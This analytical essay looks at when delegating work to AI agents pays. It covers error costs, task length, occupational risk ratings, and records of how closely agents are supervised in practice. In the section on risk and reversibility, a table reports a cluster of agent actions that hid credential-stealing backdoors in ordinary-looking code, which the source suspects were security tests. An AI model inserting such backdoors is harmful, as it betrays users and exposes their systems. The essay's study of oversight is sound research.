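In the second column, very long tasks become worth delegating again because the wages saved eventually exceed the whole loss from a failure. This is unrealistic, since a failed 100-hour project normally wastes 100 hours of work as well as causing other damage. The last column therefore adds the wages for the task to the loss from each failure. With that change, very long tasks no longer become worth delegating again, and tasks of any length are no longer worth delegating at $1,000.

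Raising the cost of an error beyond $10,000 hardly shortens the longest task worth delegating. Even if an error costs $100,000, it still makes sense to give the agent tasks of up to about 18 minutes, because it makes no more errors than the person on tasks that short.

This result assumes that people have a 2% error rate at every task length, which is doubtful because people also fail more often on longer tasks. One discussion of METR's data, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, suggests that by Claude Opus 4.5 the models' success rate was falling with task length about as gradually as that of the people METR timed. If the person also has a constant hazard, with a 2% chance of an error in a one-hour task, then whether delegation pays depends almost entirely on the cost of an error and hardly on task length. Delegation still pays at any length if an error costs $1,000. At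 $10,000, it does not pay for any task under 40 hours, because the agent is less reliable than the person at every length.

The results also depend on the choice of curve. With the logistic curve from the earlier table, the 20-minute limit for a $10,000 error drops to about 5 minutes. For a $1,000 error, tasks between about 11 minutes and 2 hours long are slightly unprofitable.

In this model, progress in AI greatly raises the limit on task length. If the horizon rises from 10 hours to 40, the limit for tasks where an error costs $10,000 rises eightfold, from 20 minutes to about 2 hours 40 minutes. With a longer horizon, each extra hour adds less risk, so the labor savings can offset the expected cost of errors on longer tasks.

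The figure of $5 an hour for the agent may also be too low for long tasks. In a 2026 essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used METR's data to compare what agents cost with the length of the tasks they can do. He found some evidence that the cost per hour of human work was rising as the horizons grew, and that some models were already approaching human wages. But a higher price makes little difference where errors are expensive. If the agent cost $50 an hour instead of $5, the limit for a $10,000 error would fall only from 20 minutes to 19. For a $1,000 error, though, the higher price would rule out tasks between about 1.2 and 8.5 hours.

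### Is the risk of failure really constant?

When an agent attempts tasks near its 50% horizon, much of the risk of failure comes from which task it gets rather than from bad luck along the way. METR ran GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, and it succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. If failures struck at random, only a few percent of tasks would show either pattern over six attempts.

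An older result supports this. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts on a benchmark of retail customer service tasks. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded in eight attempts out of eight only 2% of the time, but it did so 25% of the time.

An employer with a repetitive task can try the agent on it and may find that it nearly always works, even if the average for tasks of that length is poor. But retrying helps less than the constant-hazard model implies. Suppose an agent with a 10-hour horizon does a 10-hour job in 20 half-hour parts, and a perfect check after each part allows one retry. If failures are random, the chance of finishing the job rises from 50% to about 98%. But if the agent always fails at one of the parts, the retry fails too.

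Differences between tasks can also make the hazard appear to fall with length when it does not fall during any single run. The agent fails early on the hardest tasks, so the tasks it is still working on after an hour tend to be the easier ones. A Weibull curve with k below 1 could describe such a mixture, even if the agent becomes no more reliable as it works.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, examined individual steps to see what happens during a run, using nine models and artificial tasks in which each step depends on the last. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain of links and could find each link only by inspecting the one before. GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time with chains of two or four links, 20% of the time with eight and 7% with sixteen.

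Assuming a constant chance of failure per step fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. In other cases, this assumption can be badly wrong. On the hidden chain task, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of the eight-link chains, which would imply about 76% for sixteen links, but it succeeded on only 13% of those. The models were old or small by late 2026 standards, so the shape of the decline is more informative than the success rates.

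Mittal's evidence does not prove the paper's conclusion that the hazard rises during a run. Average accuracy per step falls from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, but an early mistake often causes later ones, so the average would fall even if the chance of a first mistake stayed the same. The paper's projections for real work are also inconsistent with its own model. The reported average reliability of 61% per step would give a success rate of about 2% after eight steps, but the paper projects 42%.

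An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes could avoid this decline. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such repairs in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The typical fatal error occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. In 31% of the runs, something flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Because every run failed, these figures do not show how often agents correct themselves and succeed. The figures also rely on annotation by an AI model. Still, the results suggest that for many long tasks, a check near the start would be more useful than one near the end.

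### Does success always fall with length?

Task length is a poor guide to difficulty for AI when a task takes a human between 2 and 30 minutes. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks without assuming a fixed shape for the relation between human completion time and difficulty. Difficulty hardly changed with length within that range, but rose steadily with length below and above it. The 20-minute limit in the calculation above is within this range, so an employer has little reason to treat a 10-minute task as safer than a 25-minute one.

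The effect of length also depends on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks, which they estimated would take a person from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours, and gave partial credit for unfinished work. The average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. The average in document processing, which included merging spreadsheets and finding contradictions between policies, fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Agents therefore scored higher on software than on documents when the tasks were short, and lower when they were long. If length and success alone decided adoption, long document tasks should go to agents before long programming tasks.

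Data from inside AI companies show a similar spread. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

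By contrast, an agent with a 40-hour horizon and a constant hazard would succeed on about 95% of three-hour tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that the 80% horizons implied by benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of measuring them directly. But the gap is in the direction that METR's warnings about messy work suggest.

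*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study by MIT researchers, is the strongest challenge to the idea that AI success falls steeply as tasks get longer. It went beyond software to more than 3,000 text-based tasks from O*NET, and people who do those jobs judged whether the AI's work was good enough to use. Success fell much more gradually with length than in METR's data. Models from mid-2024 succeeded on about half of the tasks that take a person three to four hours, when the best horizons on METR's software tasks were well under an hour.

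Both sets of results can be right, because the studies test different things. METR's agents have to carry out many dependent steps and pass an automatic test. In the MIT study, a model produces a piece of text, and a worker may accept it despite small flaws. One wrong line can stop a program from running, but a long report with a weak paragraph can still be usable. For much office work, then, length may be a poor predictor of whether the AI will succeed. The number of steps that depend on each other may matter more, but O*NET records neither this number nor task length.

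## How are error cost and task length measured across occupations?

O*NET records how serious mistakes are in each occupation, but not how long tasks take. The ratings come from its Work Context survey, which asks about job conditions and is answered mostly by people who do the job. Five of the survey's questions are relevant to error cost. Each has five possible answers, scored from 1 to 5, and O*NET publishes the average for each occupation with its sample size and standard error. The table describes the questions and gives some of the answers from O*NET's *Software Developers* and *Registered Nurses*.

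| Item | Question | Software developers | Registered nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of Error | How serious the result would usually be "if the worker made a mistake that was not easily correctable" | 43% chose one of the two mildest answers | 57% extremely serious, 15% serious, 11% not serious at all |
| Impact of Decisions | How much the worker's decisions usually affect other people or the employer's image, reputation or finances | 49% moderate, 31% minor, 13% none | 55% very important, 27% important, 11% moderate |
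| Frequency of Decision Making | How often the worker has to make decisions that affect other people or the organization's finances, image or reputation | 39% at least once a year but not every month | 65% every day |
| Freedom to Make Decisions | How free the worker is to decide things without supervision | 41% a lot, 46% some, 13% limited | 49% a lot, 32% some, 16% very little |
| Importance of Being Exact or Accurate | How much it matters that the work is very precise | 41% extremely, 44% very | 58% extremely, 31% very |

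Consequence of Error comes closest to error cost. The nurses' average is at least 3.7. The developers' average is at most about 3.6, even if everyone who did not choose one of the two mildest answers chose the most severe one. Other occupations differ much more. Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*, part of an online encyclopedia that republishes O*NET data, gives an average of 3.03 across 894 occupations, with pharmacists at 4.83 and order clerks at 1.61. Both jobs include record-keeping that an agent could do, so comparing them is more informative than comparing surgeons with roofers.

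The other items are less useful. Developers and nurses are almost equally likely to call accuracy very or extremely important (85% and 89%), and Singulariki's *Importance of Being Exact or Accurate* gives a high average of 4.17 across all occupations. Freedom to Make Decisions is about supervision. An unsupervised worker's mistake is less likely to be caught, but it may be harmless. Poets, for example, presumably have plenty of freedom, but their Consequence of Error score is only 1.57. Frequency of Decision Making affects how much harm a worker could do in a year, but not how much a single failure does.

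### What the ratings leave out

The Consequence of Error item covers only mistakes that are hard to correct. Suppose workers in one job can undo 99% of their mistakes at no cost, workers in another can undo half, and each remaining mistake costs $10,000 in both jobs. The two jobs would get the same rating, even though the average mistake costs $100 in the first and $5,000 in the second. The item therefore leaves out much of what makes programming tolerant of errors, which is that programmers can usually discard bad code before anyone uses it.

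The scale is also coarse. Motorcycle mechanics and nuclear power reactor operators both score 4.61, slightly above anesthesiologists at 4.53. A badly repaired brake can kill a rider, so the mechanics' high score is reasonable, but a reactor accident could harm far more people. The delegation rule requires a loss in dollars, but a score of 4 does not mean twice the loss of a score of 2.

Each occupation has a single rating, so error cost can seem to have less effect than it does. If a hospital uses an agent to reorder gloves long before it lets one choose a drug dose, occupation-level data will show an agent entering dangerous work.

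Finally, workers rate the consequences of human mistakes, so the ratings don't account for ways an agent's mistakes could be more or less harmful. An agent that has misunderstood a billing rule may apply it wrongly to every customer before anyone notices, whereas a tired clerk may get a few bills wrong. An agent can also be safer than a person, for example if its employer lets it draft payments but not send them.

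### Exposure adjusted for critical work

*Labor Market Exposure to AI* (2023), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Pizzinelli and colleagues, combines ratings like these with exposure scores. It takes the exposure scores by Felten, Raj and Seamans and reduces each occupation's score according to its complementarity, an estimate of how likely AI is to support the worker rather than replace them. One of the six components of complementarity is criticality, which combines Consequence of Error, Freedom to Make Decisions and Frequency of Decision Making. The others cover communication, responsibility for others, physical conditions, how routine the work is, and how much preparation the job requires.

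The reasoning behind the criticality component is that society will be less willing to let AI work unsupervised where decisions are critical. The adjusted score is

E × [1 − (θ − θ_min)]

where E is the original exposure, θ is complementarity on a scale from 0 to 1, and θ_min is the lowest complementarity of any occupation. If two occupations both have an exposure of 0.80, and their complementarity is 0.1 and 0.4 above the minimum, their adjusted scores are 0.72 and 0.48.

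The seriousness of errors has only a small effect on the adjusted score. If all six components count equally, and so do the three items within criticality, Consequence of Error makes up one eighteenth of θ. Moving from the mildest answer to the most severe would then lower an exposure of 0.80 to about 0.76. An occupation can have a low adjusted score mainly because it involves public speaking or a long education, so the score is a poor measure of error cost.

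### A limit on risky work

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, give risk a much larger role. They had four open-weight language models score O*NET's 2,087 Detailed Work Activities for feasibility, from 0 to 3, and for risk, from 1 to 5. The risk score is for a failure by an AI, not by a worker, and each level comes with examples:

- 1 = a draft with typos
- 2 = an incorrect internal email
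- 3 = the loss of one client or a minor financial loss
- 4 = legal action, a severe reputation crisis or a major safety incident
- 5 = danger to life, the loss of a license or bankruptcy

Rating activities instead of occupations lets a nurse's medication work and supply work get different scores. But the models rate each activity without information about its occupation, so taking payment for a coffee and taking payment for a house could get the same score, even though an error in the house payment could cost far more.

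Gao and Huang then convert each pair of scores into an automation index, using a fixed rule:

| Feasibility | Risk 1 or 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Risk 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The index cannot exceed 0.3 at risk level 4, however capable the AI is, and is always zero at level 5. A task's score is the lowest score among its activities. A task with four activities that score 1.0 and one that scores zero therefore scores zero, although the average would be 0.8. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance.

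Data scientists score highest, at 0.71. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons score zero, but so do dishwashers, whose mistakes are seldom dangerous. An activity scores zero if it is either infeasible or extremely risky, so a low score alone doesn't show that risk is the obstacle. The feasibility scale also partly measures risk. Its lowest level covers both work that needs complex physical interaction and "critical moral and legal final decisions". A model applying this scale could give a judge's ruling zero for feasibility because the stakes are high, even if the model could write the ruling well.

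### How reliable are the risk scores?

Gao and Huang compared the models' scores with those of 31 experts on 100 activities. Eleven worked in technology, and the other 20 in law, ethics, human resources or management. Experts and models agreed closely on feasibility, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but much less on risk, where the correlation was 0.57 for the technology experts and 0.53 for the others. Risk is therefore the less reliable score, although the limits in the rule depend on it.

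| Activities | Models' average risk score | Technology experts | Risk and management experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four models agreed | 3.80 | 3.62 | 3.65 |
| Models disagreed slightly | 3.31 | 3.30 | 3.45 |
| Models disagreed strongly | 2.51 | 2.69 | 2.86 |

On the activities where the models disagreed most, the risk and management experts' scores were 0.35 points higher than the models'. Gao and Huang call this an "institutional premium" and attribute it to experience of legal liability. But where the models agreed, the same experts' scores were 0.15 points lower. Their averages are closer to the middle of the scale at both ends, which could also happen if the experts were less certain than the models or used the scale more cautiously. The technology experts' scores show the same pattern, but weaker.

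Gao and Huang also tested whether changing the limits would alter the occupational ranking. In a permissive version, a fully feasible activity scores 1.0 at risk level 3 and 0.7 at level 4. In a strict version, every activity at level 4 or above scores zero. The rankings barely changed, correlating with the original at 0.99 and 0.98. Gao and Huang conclude that their ranking is robust and that risk outweighs capability in determining it.

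The correlations support the first conclusion but not the second. If raising the score for high-risk work from 0.3 to 0.7 hardly changes the order of occupations, the treatment of level 4 risk cannot be the main reason for that order. Differences in feasibility may explain most of it. The absolute ban at level 5 could still matter, since all three versions included it. A better test would be to remove risk from the formula and measure how much the ranking changes.

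### The Agent Delegability Index

The Agent Delegability Index, from *The Delegation Divide*, separates feasibility from legal risk more fully. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño used two Claude models to rate 18,796 O*NET tasks on the index's four levels and to record separately whether a physical, accountability, trust or access barrier applied. The two models' ratings differed for 32.5% of tasks, and the index used the lower rating for those.

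| Level | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| No meaningful role | 25.9% |
| Augmentation | 24.1% |
| Partial delegation | 47.6% |
| Full delegation | 2.4% |

The accountability barrier (a legal or professional requirement that a human do or sign the task) covers 44.8% of professional work, 40.0% of technicians' work and 35.5% of managers' work, but only 10.8% of clerical work, when tasks are weighted by importance and frequency. This fits the idea that clerical work tolerates errors better. But the barrier records only whether someone must answer for the work, not how much a mistake would cost. For example, the law may require a signature on a routine form but not before a trader places an order that could lose millions.

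Lack of access to the necessary systems, data or places is a barrier in 74.0% of managers' work and 64.2% of professionals' work, which makes it more common there than accountability. An employer could remove much of this barrier by connecting an agent to the right systems, without making errors less serious. If agents are rare in professional work, missing access may be as good an explanation as fear of mistakes.

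The figure of 2.4% for full delegation depends heavily on when a person needs to check the work. A group led by one of the paper's authors rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. The group put 50 tasks (17%) at full delegation, and the index had put 42 of those 50 at partial delegation. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño say the disagreement is almost entirely about whether a human must check the result. Under the delegation rule, whether a human must check depends on the cost of an error and the cost of checking, so even this feasibility rating seems to include a judgment about error cost.

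The ratings also depend on the prompt. With a short, neutral instruction, Claude Sonnet 5.5 put 37.6% of 1,500 sampled tasks at partial or full delegation. The figure rose to 56.8% with a coding product's default instructions, which told the model it was an agent with tools. The index uses the neutral instruction, whose ratings agreed better with the human ratings.

Despite its extra detail, the index ranks occupations in nearly the same order as the Eloundou scores, with a correlation of 0.93 across occupational groups. Before collecting the data, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had said that a correlation above 0.80 would mean their index added little beyond exposure. They now say that its contribution lies in the levels, the barriers and its coverage of 146 countries.

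Part of this overlap comes from the divide between office and manual work. The share of work open to partial or full delegation is 64% to 82% in the four office groups and 12% to 18% in the four manual groups. Any two sensible measures of what software can do would show that division. The correlation among office occupations alone could be lower. But the overall ranking is too similar to exposure to serve as an independent measure of error tolerance.

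### Risk as an assumption

Gao and Huang's index assumes that risk blocks automation, so it cannot be used as evidence that it does. They chose to assign zero to life-threatening activities, which means the low scores of dangerous occupations don't show what employers do. Their data contain no records of adoption, and they describe the limits of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 as heuristic values that later research could adjust using insurance and company data. The IMF index has the same problem to a lesser degree, since a higher criticality score always reduces adjusted exposure.

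When an index combines feasibility and risk in a single score, comparing it with actual use would not separate their effects. If agents are rare in occupations with low scores, employers may be avoiding risk, or the agents may be unable to do the work. The index could even predict use well with wrong assumptions about risk if its feasibility ratings were good.

The delegability index has a related weakness, although it does not automatically lower a task's level when the accountability barrier applies. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño say that clerical work reaches full delegation because it has few accountability and trust barriers. Their evidence comes from the same two models, which assigned each task's level and barriers in a single answer. If a model's answers reflect an assumption that licensed work will stay with people, that assumption could produce both the barrier and the lower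 level. The association would then be between two ratings from the same model and would not reflect employers' decisions.

The separate ratings are still useful, because researchers could compare how often people hand agents activities with the same feasibility score but different risk scores. If use falls as risk rises, that would support the hypothesis, since neither score is based on records of use. Researchers could run the same test with Consequence of Error or the accountability barrier. Official data may not make this easier soon, as the 16 indexes of AI's impact that Putka and colleagues propose for O*NET cover different aspects of job performance rather than the consequences of failures.

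### Estimating task length

O*NET's frequency ratings give only a rough limit on task length. A task a worker does every hour normally takes less than an hour, but one that comes up once a year could take five minutes or two months. The ratings also don't show how much of the working year each task takes.

The delegability index's main result is that 35.2% of "task time" in world employment is at least partly delegable. However, the index weights each task by its importance multiplied by its average frequency category, from 1 to 7, without accounting for how long the task takes. The categories also understate differences in frequency. In a working year of about 2,000 hours, someone might do an hourly task 2,000 times and a yearly task once, yet the hourly task gets only seven times the weight if both are equally important. The percentage is therefore closer to a share of an occupation's weighted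 task list than a share of its hours.

Researchers can ask language models to estimate task lengths that haven't been measured. The two models that rated tasks for the delegability index also estimated how many minutes a competent person needs to do each task once. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño use these estimates to study which task lengths are most delegable, but they describe them as the models' view, not measured durations. They report how closely the models agree with human raters and how consistent a model is when it repeats a rating, but these figures are for delegation levels and don't establish that the time estimates are accurate.

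Timing people, as METR does for many of its tasks, is more reliable, although times for the same task vary a lot from person to person. Timing even one example of every O*NET task would require nearly 19,000 measurements.

Many task statements describe work with no single correct length. O*NET's list for software developers includes modifying existing software to correct errors, adapt it to new hardware or improve its performance. That could mean changing one line or spending months on a migration. The nurses' list includes both recording vital signs, which takes minutes, and planning programs to improve a community's health, which may take months. For the broader statements, researchers would do better to time several concrete examples and report the range than to give one number.

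A moderate error in estimating task length can reverse the decision to delegate. In the earlier example with a constant hazard, the agent has a 10-hour horizon and a mistake costs $10,000, so delegation pays for tasks of up to about 20 minutes. Delegating a 15-minute task gains about $52 on average, but if the task really takes 45 minutes, delegating it loses about $235 on average.

Across many tasks, random errors make length look less important than it is. In a simple linear model with length as the only predictor, the estimated effect is

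estimated effect = true effect × V / (V + U)

where V is the variance of the true lengths and U is the variance of the errors, both on a logarithmic scale. If true lengths typically differ from their average by a factor of 4 and the estimates are typically off by a factor of 2, the effect looks 20% smaller than it really is. If the estimates are also off by a factor of 4, it looks half as large. A well-measured capability score could then predict deployment better than task length even if length mattered more to employers.

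Models' rating errors may be systematic. A model that treats a task as easy may assign it both a short time and a high delegation level, which would make short tasks look more delegable than they are. Researchers can reduce this problem by taking task lengths from one source, such as timed work, and delegation levels from another, such as records of what agents do.

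## Where are agents working now, and how closely are they watched?

Software engineering makes up about half of the activity in one of the largest public records of agents at work, and most of the recorded actions carry little risk. The record comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It covers late 2025 and early 2026 and draws on Anthropic's public API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software, and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

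Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent, such as running a command or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

Counting tool calls inflates software's share. An agent that fixes a bug may read and edit files dozens of times, while one that answers a customer's question may need only two or three calls. If software accounts for half of all calls, and its average job takes ten times as many calls as the average job elsewhere, then software makes up 9% of jobs. If its average job takes three times as many, it makes up 25%. Anthropic acknowledges the bias but cannot correct it because it has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions.

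### Risk and reversibility

Anthropic had Claude score the calls for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 means that nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 means that it could do substantial harm. Autonomy is low if the agent appears to be following explicit instructions and high if it appears to be working independently. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged their scores. These are some of the groups it picked out for high risk or high autonomy:

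| Actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding backdoors that steal access keys in ordinary-looking code | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
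| Monitoring the health of a computer system | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Few groups of actions combine high risk with high autonomy. The group involving backdoors does, but Anthropic believes many of these actions are security tests, which it cannot distinguish from real use. The analysis also leaves out groups of actions that too few customers perform, so it could miss a rare and dangerous use.

The risk scores are a poor measure of how much harm an error would cause. Claude assigned them using its general judgment instead of fixed criteria, and Anthropic recommends them only for comparing actions. Even some of these comparisons look doubtful. Cryptocurrency trading scores only half a point higher than sending meeting reminders, although a bad trade can lose a lot of money and is hard to reverse. Anthropic could not tell whether any of the trades took place, so some may have been simulated.

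About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the calls, about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to take an irreversible action, such as emailing a customer. The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher. If jobs average 20 calls and none includes more than one irreversible action, 0.8% of calls corresponds to 16% of jobs.

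These figures are only weak evidence for the hypothesis that agents are deployed first where errors do little harm. Most steps in almost any office job are reading, searching and drafting, so agents in high-stakes occupations would also take mostly harmless actions. Knowing how often people take irreversible actions when they do the same work would be more informative.

The 73% is an upper limit on the human involvement visible in the data. In manual checks, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a user's message may appear in the record only because an agent is moderating it. But a customer's staff may also review an agent's work later, in a system Anthropic cannot see.

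People took some part in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This is surprising under the delegation rule, because agents usually fail more often on complex tasks, which makes a check more valuable. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many of them, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more independence. Automated tests of models could also lower the rate of human involvement in complex tasks. One of Anthropic's examples of such a task is an autonomous search for unknown security flaws, which is also a common way to test a model and needs nobody watching.

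### How long agents run

Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The longest turns grew between October 2025 and January 2026, when the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It then fell somewhat as the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, perhaps because new users brought different work.

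Anthropic concludes that people allow agents less autonomy than the agents could handle, and calls the difference a "deployment overhang". One of its arguments is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models cannot be the only cause. This evidence is limited, because the rise would also be gradual if users switched to new models at different times.

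Anthropic also compares its figures with METR's, which gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. As Anthropic says, time horizons and running times are not directly comparable. If an agent works six times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers about four hours of human work, which is close to the horizon. The comparison is therefore consistent with an overhang in typical use but provides little evidence about the longest runs.

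Results from Anthropic's staff are better evidence that people could delegate more to agents. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged which sessions succeeded, and the staff know the tool unusually well.

Running times are also uneven at OpenAI. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examined the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had Codex running for a total of 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible because they run several agents at once. About 29% of Codex users at OpenAI ran five or more agents simultaneously at some point in a week. Outside the company, about two thirds of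 users never ran two at the same time.

People are also giving Codex longer tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of users with personal accounts made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The share who made a request of at least one hour's work rose from 35.4% to 70.2%. An AI model estimated these lengths from the text of the requests. The measure counts each user's longest request in a month, so it could rise just because people send more requests. The figures also don't measure how often Codex completed the long tasks.

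### How supervision changes with experience

By default, Claude Code users must approve each action before it runs, but they can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

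Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that people stop approving every step and instead watch for problems. This is plausible in programming, where bad code is easy to discard. But the figures don't prove that any one person's habits changed. Everyone in this comparison signed up after September 19, 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions were very heavy users, and they may have trusted the agent more from the start. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Some new users may not have found the setting yet.

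Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, it most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% were to get approval before acting. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments, so frequent questions do not guarantee that it will ask before making a serious mistake.

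Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, again using a model to classify the transcripts. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was done, and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Claude averaged about ten actions per prompt overall, about 16 in sessions where it did most of the planning, and eight in sessions where the user controlled the execution.

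People who knew more about the subject handed over longer stretches of work. A typical prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to end in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests. This pattern is consistent with Huang and colleagues' model of delegation, which predicts that someone who is better at spotting errors may hand over more. But experts may also give clearer instructions, which would lead to longer runs and more success even if nobody checked the output.

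### The same task in a different product

How much people hand over also depends on the product they use. The June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic's series on how Claude is used, rates from 1 to 5 how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code scored an average of 0.37 points higher than a group combining ordinary chat with Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. It scored higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output.

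About two thirds of the gap arises because people hand over the same tasks more fully in Claude Code. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that does so has a single human prompt. The rest of the gap comes from differences in what people produce.

Claude Code users more often choose Opus, Anthropic's more capable line of models, but this does not explain the whole gap, because Claude Code still scores 0.26 points higher among conversations that use the cheaper Sonnet models. The harm from errors is not an obvious explanation either, since a mistake in a blog post does about the same damage whichever product is used. The design of the products and the habits of the people who choose them are more likely causes. A study that compares programmers in Claude Code with lawyers in a chat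 window would therefore mix the effect of the product with the effect of the work.

In chat and Cowork, people stay more involved when the work is more valuable. Work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations have 1.53 times as many turns as those about tasks from the worst-paid third. But pay is only loosely related to how much harm an error would do, and more valuable work may just take longer to discuss.

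### What companies allow their agents to do

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 teams that build agents and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results cover 86 systems in regular use or pilot projects. Where data were available, 68% of systems took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five.

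In this survey, finance is almost as common as technology. Builders, who could choose more than one field, assigned 48% of the systems to technology, 44% to finance and banking and 42% to corporate services. By contrast, finance made up at most a few percent of Anthropic's tool calls. The two results are compatible because the survey gives a bank's rarely used agent the same weight as a coding agent with a million users. Finance may also be overrepresented because the sample leans toward the researchers' professional contacts, and four of the researchers work at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo.

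Companies often make agents safer to use in risky fields by limiting what the agents can do. Sixteen of 20 interviewed teams used workflows with a structure fixed in advance. One agent helps clinicians prepare requests for insurance approval by looking up the patient's coverage, reviewing medical necessity and identifying risks, always in that order. Another investigates faults in live computer systems but can only read data and write reports for engineers. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests. Several teams first released agents within their own companies, where mistakes do less harm and experts are close by.

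The interviews are some of the most direct evidence that the consequences of errors affect how companies deploy agents, because the builders gave them as a reason for their choices. The interviews are weaker evidence about which tasks companies give to agents first, because Pan and colleagues studied only systems that had reached at least a pilot. They could not compare these with projects that companies rejected as too dangerous.

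Among the 31 surveyed systems with data on evaluation, 74% relied on people to judge the agent's output and 52% used a language model as a judge, usually together with people. Coding agents were unusual because compilers and tests could check their work quickly. The insurance agent's mistakes might become apparent only through a financial loss or a delayed approval. The survey is about a year old, and the step limits in particular may have loosened since.

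### Has software's share fallen?

Anthropic does not appear to have repeated its count of tool calls, so there is no newer figure to set directly against the 50%. The other records count different things:

| Record | What it counts | Period | Software's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's API | Tool calls | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nearly 50% |
| Claude Code | Sessions | October 2025 to April 2026 | 56% writing, fixing, testing or orchestrating code, and 17% operating software |
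| Cowork | Sessions | May 2026 | 8.7% software development, and 7% infrastructure |
| Survey by Pan and colleagues | Systems | April to November 2025 | 48% in technology, including uses other than programming |

The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* reports Anthropic's analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions. The largest category, at 33.4%, was business operations, such as combining status updates into a report or reconciling spreadsheets. Writing and other content made up 16.4%. Programmers mostly use Claude Code for programming, which partly explains software's low share of Cowork use. In one of Anthropic's examples, a lawyer does the legal analysis herself and has Cowork format and file documents, which is one of the safer tasks in a high-stakes profession. Finance has no separate category because Anthropic thinks it is mostly part of business operations.

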